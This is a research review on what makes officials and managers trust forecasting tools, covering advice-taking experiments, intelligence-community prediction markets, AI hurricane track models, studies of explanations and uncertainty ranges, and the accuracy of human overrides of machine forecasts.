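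In the first experiment, 107 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey looked at the price charts of 12 stocks. One group also saw advice that was off by about 3% on average, with ranges that contained the actual price for 10 of the 12 stocks. Another saw advice that was off by about 15%, with ranges that contained the actual price for only two. A third group saw no advice. The students then forecast the prices of 12 more stocks, were all given the same new advice and could revise their forecasts.

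Students who had seen accurate advice moved 42% of the way towards the new advice, while those who had seen inaccurate advice and those who had seen none both moved 18%. A bad record therefore seemed no worse than no record, perhaps because people already discount an adviser they know nothing about. But a second measure of influence, which also counts movement away from the advice, showed no significant difference between the groups.

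The second experiment varied the adviser's status. Some of the 93 students were told that the advice came from a well-known financial analyst, and others that it came from a taxi driver. (Taxi drivers in Turkey often discuss the economy with passengers.) The students moved 47% of the way towards the analyst's advice and 24% towards the driver's. Those who weren't told the source moved 40%, which was not significantly different from the figure for the analyst.

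The last two experiments combined status with track record, the first with students and the second with professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice in industries such as banking, defence and energy. The table shows how far each group moved towards the advice.

| Stated source | Past accuracy | 65 students | 82 professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analyst | High | 46% | 45% |
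| Financial analyst | Low | 15% | 36% |
| Taxi driver | High | 31% | 34% |
| Taxi driver | Low | 16% | 25% |

Once they had seen a track record, the adviser's status made no significant difference to the students but still mattered to the professionals. For the professionals, a good record added 9 points and an analyst's title added 11. An analyst with a poor record had about as much influence on them as a taxi driver with a good one, although the analyst's past errors were five times as large.

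If managers behave like these professionals, they could still prefer a respected specialist with a bad record to a tool with a good one, so the tool's developer would need a respected backer as well as good scores. The evidence is limited, though. Each group had only about 20 professionals, and none of the labels described a machine. The percentages also leave out the 28% of the professionals' responses that moved away from the advice or overshot it.

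The participants also saw 12 forecasts and their outcomes just before they had to decide. A manager who reads in a brochure that a tool was 80% accurate hasn't seen its individual forecasts compared with outcomes, and one who buys a tool for 20-year forecasts can't see that comparison before deciding.

### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

Forecasts of international politics can resolve much sooner than technology forecasts, so the intelligence agencies had a better chance than most technology offices of building a track record. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes what happened when the agencies built one.

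In 2010, IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Like SciCast, it turned people's trades into a probability. The agencies used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports.

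From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), in which research teams competed to find the best way to combine forecasts. Members of the public stated their probabilities directly, which is easier than trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It taught people to use base rates and avoid common biases, and it put them into teams. It also gave extra weight to the most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. Its combined forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

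Neither the market nor ACE had much effect on intelligence reporting. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market during the years it ran, which is one or two a year. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include ACE's forecasts in a finished report, although the agencies circulated its training materials.

The market also lacked a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which works across the agencies, took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mission of researching and developing new methods. Funding ran out in 2020. On this account, the market ended because no office would take it on, even though its forecasts were good.

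People made every judgment in both systems, as they did in SciCast. An analyst who left the market out of a report was ignoring other people with access to the classified network. Distrust of machines therefore can't be the main reason officials made so little use of these forecasts, although some may have disliked the algorithm that ACE used to weight its forecasters. Their reluctance to use FUSE's automated forecasts doesn't show that they hold machines to a higher standard, since they also made little use of their own colleagues' pooled forecasts.

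### Why analysts left the forecasts out

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the two systems. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers compared the interviewees' answers with five possible explanations.

Fifteen interviewees (60%) raised bureaucratic politics. Analysts had no professional reason to use the market, and no agency was responsible for introducing new analytic tools across the community. Some thought the market might even be a threat because it gave a junior analyst's forecast the same weight as a senior one's. One interviewee thought middle managers might fear that it would "create a system of accountability" by recording their mistakes.

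Fourteen interviewees (56%) described a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, mostly among decision-makers. One thought most major foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another said the tools' designers had tried to make analysis more accurate rather than more useful.

Twelve interviewees (48%) said that analysts and officials doubted the forecasts' value or didn't know how good they were. One analyst admitted he had assumed the participants were bored people without a real job. Only two interviewees raised ease of use, and two raised lack of transparency.

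The last figure is surprising, since the officials in the IDA study said so much about black boxes. But when Samotin and colleagues asked what an intelligence report should include alongside a crowd forecast, most answers were about the method behind it. The interviewees evidently wanted to know how the system worked, though they didn't think that not knowing had stopped people from using it. Objections to the method might have become more common if more people had tried to use the forecasts.

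The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers mainly asked how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, not why the old ones had failed. They also counted an answer towards an explanation if any one of them saw a connection. For instance, they treated the advice to find a powerful sponsor as a sign of lack of interest, though it fits bureaucratic politics just as well. The order of the top three explanations therefore means little, but the gap between these and the other two is more convincing.

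The researchers found most of the interviewees through their own contacts, many of them in forecasting, so the interviewees probably liked the tools more than the average analyst did. All three researchers had also published with Mellers and Tetlock. The researchers assumed that the agencies' neglect of accurate forecasts was puzzling, but it would have been less puzzling to someone who thought the market had asked the wrong questions. Samotin and colleagues note that the interviews record perceptions, which could be wrong, and suggest that the agencies run a larger classified study.

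### What the interviewees recommended

Interviewees who complained of a lack of interest most often suggested finding a senior champion, preferably one with a budget. If an important reader of intelligence reports regularly asked for the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it. One interviewee suggested putting some of the forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want the same attention.

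This would deal with the incentives quickly, but it would make the tool dependent on one senior official, whose successor may have other priorities. A permanent office takes longer to create but is harder to remove. Samotin and colleagues favour giving future systems to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ideally with a new unit for analytic tools. Ten interviewees named that office as the best place for them, while eight chose the National Intelligence Council, which had previously given up the market.

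Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents thought analysts would treat this as a formality or come to resent the tool. In Lee and See's terms, such a rule can produce reliance without trust. It might still lead to trust later if it gave analysts enough experience with the forecasts, but only if someone tracked how accurate the forecasts were.

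Other suggestions were more modest. Interviewees wanted questions based on the National Security Council's priorities, short-term questions that would give analysts quick results, and forecasts that were easier to cite under the rules for finished reports.

One interviewee thought a few stories of forecasts that changed a senior official's decision would do more to win support for the tools than any rigorous study of their accuracy. He may be right about how to persuade managers, but such stories are a poor guide to how much managers should trust a tool. A system that produces thousands of forecasts will have some spectacular successes even if it is mediocre, and its promoters can choose which ones to talk about.

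### AI models at the National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and strength of tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific every six hours, up to five days ahead. After each season it compares its forecasts with the storms' actual paths and publishes the errors, along with those of the computer models its forecasters consulted. It also calculates how much each forecast improves on a simple baseline that uses the behavior of past storms and the current storm's motion, but no data on the state of the atmosphere.

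The center first used AI-based models in its real-time operations in the 2025 season, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The best of them came from Google DeepMind. The table compares that model's average error in predicting storm positions with that of the center's official forecasts, in nautical miles. Each comparison uses the same set of forecasts for both.

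| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model slightly outperformed the center in the Atlantic up to 72 hours ahead, though its errors were 15–18% smaller between 24 and 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were 27% smaller four days ahead.

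The model did less well at forecasting the strength of storms. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts of wind speed were more accurate at every range, and in the Atlantic the two were about equal. With published scores like these, a forecaster can trust the model on a storm's path and be more cautious about its wind forecasts.

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how AI models came into use at the National Hurricane Center. The center and its partners tested the models before using them for operational decisions. Forecasters then consulted them alongside their existing tools, and Hogsett says the center spent 2024 and 2025 learning about the models and building trust in them. Researchers are still working on how to explain why an AI model gives a particular answer. So the forecasters were willing to use a model they didn't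 fully understand once they could see how well it performed.

The center had advantages besides its scores. It had worked with Google DeepMind to develop the model, so its staff knew what the designers were trying to do. It had spent decades adding new models to the set that forecasters consult. And the model didn't take over anyone's job, because a person still issued the official forecast. Hogsett firmly rejects the idea that AI will replace human forecasters.

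Managers at the center also had a reason to want better forecasts. Under a federal law on government performance, the center has a public target for its forecast errors. In 2025 the target for Atlantic storm positions 48 hours ahead was 52 nautical miles, and the center missed it with an error of 53.4. A model that reduced this error would help the managers who have to report it. The intelligence agencies' middle managers may have feared this kind of record. The hurricane case therefore doesn't prove that verification alone leads to use, because the center both measured its accuracy and was answerable for it.

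Trust in the model may still be lower than its record justifies. Hogsett tells the public to focus on the official forecast because it is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That was true of most models, but not of DeepMind's 2025 storm track forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), citing data from a former branch chief at the center, reports that the model was again ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific up to 6 September 2026.

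The center's caution was still reasonable. Forecasters in the summer of 2025 couldn't know that the model would do so well, and one season contains few storms. Consistency also matters, along with average error, because people planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't jump around every six hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts changed less than those of several older models, but Cangialosi and colleagues did not include DeepMind's model in that comparison.

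Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, could have become the success story that the intelligence official wanted. Its path was hard to predict, and NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, rated DeepMind's model as the best performer, comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. Hogsett calls the storm a promising example but says the center doesn't like to judge a tool by a single success or failure. He also says older models did better in other cases.

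### Why technology offices can't get the same feedback

The 2025 comparison between DeepMind's model and the official forecasts used about 1,900 pairs of predicted positions across the two oceans. An office that resolved 20 technology forecasts a year would need 95 years to collect as many. This overstates the difference, because many of the predictions were for the same storm a few hours apart, and the Atlantic results come from only about 11 storms. But a hurricane forecaster learns how accurate each prediction was within five days, and has a new set of storms to forecast the following year.

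Storm forecasters also answer nearly the same questions each time. Everyone agrees on what a storm's position is, and the laws that govern its movement don't change, so decades of past weather are relevant to the next storm. A new type of battery and a new vaccine have much less in common than two storms do.

A technology forecast, unlike a hurricane forecast, can change the outcome it predicts. If an agency funds one field because a tool ranked it highly and rejects another because the tool gave it a low score, the first may succeed and the second may fail partly because of those funding decisions. The tool would look accurate in both cases.

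A technology office could still copy some of the center's methods. It could ask its experts and its software the same questions, publish both sets of errors and compare them with a simple baseline, such as assuming that current trends will continue. Short-term questions would give managers some early results, but these would mainly justify trust in the tool's short-term forecasts, not in the longer-range ones that many research funders want.

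### Recent attempts to bring forecasts into policy offices

Proposals since 2025 have concentrated on making forecasts relevant to decision-makers, because earlier programmes had already shown that crowds could be accurate. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in 2025, blames internal politics for much of the failure to bring forecasting into intelligence analysis. It also argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over questions that officials needed answered.

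The memo calls on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to resume crowd forecasting through a research organisation such as MITRE or RAND. Officials from the National Security Council, the Defense Department or other agencies would help write the questions. The forecasts would go into their regular briefings, and someone would later review whether they had affected any decisions. This would address the complaint about lack of interest more directly than another accuracy study would. The drawback is that relevant questions are often harder to score. For example, checking whether sanctions weakened a country's government is much harder than checking whether it tested a missile by June.

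Stratman, Patel and Scannell of MITRE similarly recommend in *Intelligence After Next* that the intelligence agencies make more use of crowd forecasts, partly to find out whether these forecasts are consistently more accurate over time. That would help persuade officials who don't know the forecasts' record, but it would do little to persuade those who know it and see no use for the numbers.

The same concerns came up at a conference in June 2026 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature. Tetlock explained that eminent experts avoid giving numbers because, if they make explicit forecasts, the best they can do is tie with less eminent people, and they may well lose. A senior analyst has the same reason to dislike a tool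 that scores everyone by the same standard.

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, was willing to use predictions up to the point of decision, but wanted a person to take responsibility before anyone acted on them. Tetlock also said that AI may soon match or beat the best human forecasters. If so, an agency could get forecasts like the market's without recruiting 4,300 people. It would still need an office to run the system and managers who ask to see the results.

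## Explanations and stated uncertainty as reasons for trust

A manager will probably want to know how a tool produced its forecasts and how confident to be in them. The officials whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed asked for both. In the experiments, stating uncertainty had more encouraging results than explaining forecasts. Explanations often make people more willing to accept a forecast without helping them notice when it is wrong.

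### What officials could mean by transparency

An audit trail is a record of the data a tool used and the steps it took. An analyst might use one to discover that a third of the papers behind a rising trend were duplicates. But a complete record can be impossible to follow if it contains millions of steps.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to work out what it will predict. If battery costs fall by 10% a year in a model, anyone can calculate that the predicted cost of a $100 battery after five years is about $59.

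Developers can also explain a forecast after it is made, when the model is too complex to follow. They often fit a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case, then report which inputs mattered most. The simple model only approximates the complex one, so the explanation can be wrong even when the forecast is right.

Officials don't necessarily need all of these. The respondent at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the office had tried Palantir and Gephi, two programs for analysing networks, and was comfortable with their methods. The office was accepting software that left analysts to interpret the results.

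### Explaining FUSE's forecasts

IARPA considered it essential that FUSE give enough evidence and argument for each technical area it nominated. Some of the researchers behind ARBITER, the FUSE system that predicted the use of technical terms, therefore worked on explaining its forecasts. *Towards Explanation of Scientific and Technological Emergence* (Michaelis, McGuinness and colleagues, 2013) introduced a first version of these explanations. *Explaining Scientific and Technical Emergence Forecasting* (Michaelis, McGuinness and colleagues, 2014) described a fuller design that combined an explanation of ARBITER's statistical model with an audit trail. An analyst could start with a forecast, look at the indicators behind it and open the evidence for each one.

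The design used ontologies, formal vocabularies that define the items in a field and how they relate. Michaelis and colleagues started from the view that a readable account of where a result came from helps people interpret it. But neither paper's abstract mentions a trial with analysts, so this work is evidence that developers can build such explanations, not that the explanations improve anyone's judgment.

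Some of the indicators would have been easy to explain to a superior. A presentation by BAE Systems (2013), which built ARBITER, treated a field as a network of people and things. It defined emergence as growth in the network's robustness, which is its ability to keep working after losing important members. Signs of robustness included a wide range of funders and types of document. Mature fields also have robust networks, so an explanation that listed a field's many funders could mislead an analyst unless it showed that the number was growing.

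Other indicators would have been harder to defend. SRI International (2013), which also worked on FUSE, looked for emerging ideas in the linguistic patterns of technical documents. An agency head may be reluctant to justify a field's funding to Congress by citing changes in how its researchers write.

### Predictors that make no intuitive sense

Sylak-Glassman and colleagues expected this conflict, in which users reject some of a tool's best predictors because they can't see why those predictors work. Sometimes a developer can solve the problem by giving the reason. For example, users may find it odd to fund a technique because papers have started to mention it in the methods section instead of the results. The developer can explain that the researchers are no longer studying the technique but using it to study something else.

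People can think of a plausible reason for almost any coincidence, so a developer who finds such a reason for a predictor should test the predictor again on outcomes that were not used to choose it.

Whether to remove a strong predictor that nobody can explain depends on how much more often officials would then follow the tool. For example, experts might be right 60% of the time, a tool with every predictor 70%, and a tool with only the intuitive predictors 65%. If officials followed the full tool in 20% of their decisions and the experts in the rest, they would be right 62% of the time. If they followed the simpler tool in 60% of their decisions, they would be right 63% of the time, even though that tool is less accurate.

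But if a good track record later persuaded officials to follow the full tool in half of their decisions, they would be right 65% of the time. Removing strong predictors to win trust could therefore be a mistake in the long run. Removing them also helps only if people rely more on a model they understand, and they may not.

### Whether people use a clear model better

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a statistical model's help. Some participants could see the model's formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom, and others could not. One version of the model used two facts about each apartment and another used eight. Both versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation could explain differences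 in how people used them.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box. For ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' final estimates, so participants would have done better to follow them.

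People who could see the formula also corrected a large error less than people who couldn't. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and divided the prices by ten.

This probably happened because the formula gave people too much to look at. In a third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out which apartments were unusual.

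A technology office could copy both changes with little effort. Analysts could write down their own forecasts before opening the tool's, and the tool could flag any technology unlike those in its data. Without such a warning, a long list of indicators could easily distract an analyst from the one figure that looks wrong.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Explanations generated for individual answers have a similar weakness. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations when the AI was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one of these studies, people sorted honest hotel reviews from deceptive ones with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help. The explanations helped, but people would have done better to leave the decision to the AI, which was 87% accurate alone.

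Bansal and colleagues therefore gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words in a review that most influenced the answer.

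On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's wrong answers on them improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, which may have taught participants to be careful.

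Suppose a tool is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, and analysts accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Adding explanations raises these acceptance rates to 90% and 60%. The analysts now accept 81% of the tool's answers instead of 68%, but their accuracy rises only from 74% to 75%. An office that judged the explanations by how often analysts used the tool would overestimate how much they helped.

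Asking users for their opinion wouldn't reveal the problem. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that a researcher had written or picked out by hand. These did not significantly improve accuracy, but on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

The participants in these experiments were online workers doing short tasks, and most of the explanations highlighted text they could already see. An audit trail like the one for FUSE could lead an analyst to evidence she had not seen, which might help her more. The workers also learned after every answer whether they were right, whereas an analyst may wait ten years to find out.

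Bansal and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence worked as well as explaining its answers. The AI's original confidence scores for the reviews were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected the scores using other reviews whose answers they knew. Few technology offices have enough resolved forecasts to make the same correction.

### Reasons given by a language model

A language model can explain any forecast on request. However, it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the reasons it lists may not be the ones that produced the forecast.

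An analyst can test a model's explanation of its forecast by changing the information the model receives. If the model attributes a forecast of cheaper batteries to three new factories, the analyst can remove the factories from the material and ask again. If the forecast stays the same, the factories probably mattered less than the explanation implied. The analyst could also add something irrelevant, such as a remark that the agency's director is enthusiastic about batteries. If the forecast rises but the new explanation doesn't mention the director, it omits a real cause. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so the analyst would need to run each version several times.

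An explanation that fails these tests can still contain facts worth checking, as a human analyst's can. But if a few highlighted words can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, a language model's fluent paragraph might persuade them more easily.

### One forecast in three forms

An official can use a forecast's stated uncertainty even if the forecast comes without an explanation. The table shows an invented forecast about a new battery in three forms that could all come from the same calculation.

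| Form | Forecast | What it lets an official decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | The battery will reach its target price in 2032 | When to schedule a purchase, but not how much delay to allow for |
| Interval | There is an 80% chance that it will reach the price between 2029 and 2038 | How early to be ready and how long to keep an alternative |
| Probability | There is a 30% chance that it will reach the price by the end of 2030 | Whether preparing for 2030 is worth the cost |

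Suppose preparing for the battery by 2030 would cost an agency $10 million, and being unprepared would cost it $40 million if the battery reached its price by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the battery reaching its price by 2030 is above 25%, so an official who knows that the chance is 30% should prepare. An official who has seen only the date of 2032 would probably wait. The interval shows that the battery could reach its price by 2030, but not how likely that is.

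How much precision an official needs depends on the decision. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found that users generally wanted short-term forecasts to be more precise than long-term ones. A nine-year interval may be precise enough for someone funding basic research but useless to someone signing a contract for next year.

A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. A tool might give two batteries the same 30% chance, basing the first forecast on twenty years of prices and the second on six papers. The official has more reason to pay for further research on the second battery, because a few new results could change its forecast a lot.

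### How officials respond to numbers

Intelligence agencies have often preferred words to numbers to express likelihood. The National Intelligence Council argued in 2007 that numerical ratings would imply more rigour than it intended, and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages for this. The worry is that a number makes a guess look scientific, so officials take risks they would otherwise avoid.

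Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials on military education programmes, most of them officers ranked around lieutenant colonel or colonel. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw the equivalent percentages, such as 65%. All then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

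The percentages didn't make officials more willing to act. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, average support for acting was lower with percentages than with words (4.52 versus 5.33), and support for waiting was higher (4.11 versus 3.14). Among the other 208 officials, who considered three operations, support for acting was only 0.10 lower overall with percentages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that percentages make officials reckless, but only mixed evidence that they make officials cautious.

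Part of the difference may come from how people interpret the words. If an official thinks "likely" means 75%, then replacing it with 65% lowers the official's estimate and should lower support. Official definitions don't fully prevent this. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood the probability terms used by the National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence less well than terms chosen using evidence of how people interpret them.

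Friedman and colleagues also asked officials to estimate probabilities about world affairs themselves. Those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, particularly if they were poor estimators to begin with. One possible reason is that an analyst who is nearly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 95%, whereas the official definition of "very likely" extends down to 80%.

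Training may reduce this problem. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A forecasting tool can generate its own probabilities, but an office would still have to check them against outcomes because language models can be overconfident too.

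### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives people's average trust.

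| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the writers, while the verbal warning lowered both. In a second experiment, the warning again lowered trust in the number but not in the writers. The range told people how far off the estimate might be and the warning didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using numbers instead of words. Still, an analyst who attaches "this forecast is uncertain" to a tool's output may lose more trust than one who gives the range.

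Larger studies also suggest that giving a range does little to reduce trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

These averages may hide disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on health risks in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Showing the same range might therefore make some managers trust a tool's developer more and others less.

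The Air Force respondents thought that showing uncertainty would build trust, but in the experiments ranges did not, on average, raise trust in the writers either. The participants were members of the public reading about present facts, not officials reading about the future. An official may be more suspicious of a forecast that has no range, knowing that the future is uncertain.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. If officials react the same way, they could treat a forecast of 2031–2033 much like one of 2025–2040. A developer could make the difference clearer by explaining what each range means for the decision, for example that the wider one is too uncertain to support a delivery date.

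### Why few interviewees blamed a lack of transparency

Transparency was among the main demands in the IDA study, but only two of the 25 people interviewed about the intelligence agencies' crowd forecasts named a lack of it as an obstacle. The simplest explanation is that a prediction market is easier to describe than ARBITER, and that analysts who doubt its forecasts at least know they came from other people.

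The interviewers also asked different questions. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues' interview guide included a question for people who didn't plan to use automated forecasts about what barriers they would have to overcome, with trust and data problems as examples. This may have prompted people to talk about trust. The interviews about crowd forecasts mainly covered how to get new systems past the research stage, which would lead people to think about budgets and sponsors.

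Alternatively, transparency may matter only once an analyst has a reason to use a tool. If her manager started asking for the crowd's forecast, she would have to defend it, and might then complain that she couldn't.

People may also misjudge what would change their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, participants said they were more confident in the two-fact formula's predictions than in the eight-fact black box's, but they followed both equally closely. Officials could likewise sincerely ask for a transparent tool and then not use it.

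An agency could test whether a lack of transparency stops analysts from citing a tool's forecasts by giving some analysts the tool with an audit trail and others the same tool without one. If it does, the analysts with the audit trail should cite the forecasts more often. The agency could also plant a few errors in the tool's data to see whether the analysts with the audit trail find them.

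## Whether human review makes machine forecasts more accurate

Officials in the IDA study wanted a person to review a machine's forecast before anyone acted on it, but only some of their reasons concerned accuracy.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

Suppose a forecasting tool gives a new battery a 70% chance of reaching its target price by 2030, and an analyst reviews the forecast for a procurement office. She may explain that the cheaper battery would make replacing a fleet of diesel trucks worthwhile. She may lower the chance to 40% because the main manufacturer has just gone bankrupt. Or she may sign the forecast unchanged, so that someone is accountable if it turns out to be wrong.

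The correction is the only one of these three jobs that an office can score for accuracy, by comparing both the 70% and the 40% with what happened. An office that keeps only the final version of each forecast can't tell whether its reviewers' corrections help. The explanation may be worth having even if the forecast stays the same. The signature lets superiors hold someone responsible but doesn't change the forecast.

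The jobs can also interfere with one another. An analyst who expects more blame for a machine's mistake than for a specialist's may move the machine's forecast towards the specialists' view, even if she has no evidence that the forecast is wrong.

### The broken-leg case

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overruling a formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive but too rare for the formula to include.

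A technology forecaster might learn that a company has closed the only factory making a component, or that a regulator has halted a drug trial. She should overrule the model if she is sure of the fact, it is decisive and the model lacks it. A feeling that researchers are losing interest in a field isn't enough, because a model that counts publications may already reflect the decline.

Meehl thought people should very seldom overrule formulas, and later comparisons of clinicians with formulas give his caution some support. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Statistical techniques were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgments, and substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006),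 which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also reports that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

These reviews compared clinicians with formulas, so they don't show what happens when a clinician sees a formula's prediction and can change it. But if clinicians often knew decisive facts that the formulas lacked, and used them well, they should have been more accurate than the formulas more often. One possible explanation is that people are good at noticing relevant facts but inconsistent in weighing them. If so, an office's analysts could contribute more by adding facts to the model's data than by replacing its conclusions.

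### How many overrides are too many

An override is a reviewer's change to a machine forecast. If the forecast is yes or no, an override either corrects an error or creates one.

If a machine gets 80 of 100 forecasts right, a reviewer who corrects half of its 20 errors adds 10 correct forecasts. But if she also overturns 10 of the 80 that were already right, accuracy stays at 80%. Her review improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than 10 of those 80, or 12.5%.

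In general, if the machine is right with probability p and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the share of correct forecasts she overturns must be below:

c × (1 − p) ÷ p

The table gives this limit for a reviewer who always catches half of the errors.

| Machine's accuracy | Accuracy gained from caught errors | Limit on correct forecasts overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20 points | 33% |
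| 80% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5 points | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 2.6% |

As a forecasting tool improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more accurate forecasts that she could make worse. A reviewer who improved one version's forecasts can therefore make the next version's less accurate, even if she works the same way as before.

An office can check whether human review makes forecasts more accurate, even if it doesn't know how accurate the machine is. For yes-or-no forecasts, review improves accuracy when more than half of the overrides turn out to be right. To check this, the office needs to record every override and wait for the outcome.

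The 50% test treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing a technology does three times as much harm as a false alarm, changing a "no" to a "yes" is worthwhile when the reviewer has more than a 25% chance of being right, while changing a "yes" to a "no" requires more than a 75% chance. A reviewer could then reasonably make the agency's forecasts less accurate overall in order to miss fewer technologies.

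### Overrides in sales forecasting

Companies have much better records of overrides than governments do. Their software predicts demand for thousands of products, planners change many of the predictions, and the companies can soon check both versions against actual sales.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes to the forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, particularly when the change was large.

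Optimism probably explains why the direction of an adjustment matters. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a talk on the same data, lists a bias towards optimism among the reasons planners adjust forecasts. It also lists a large error in the previous forecast, which is a poor reason to adjust if the error was due to chance.

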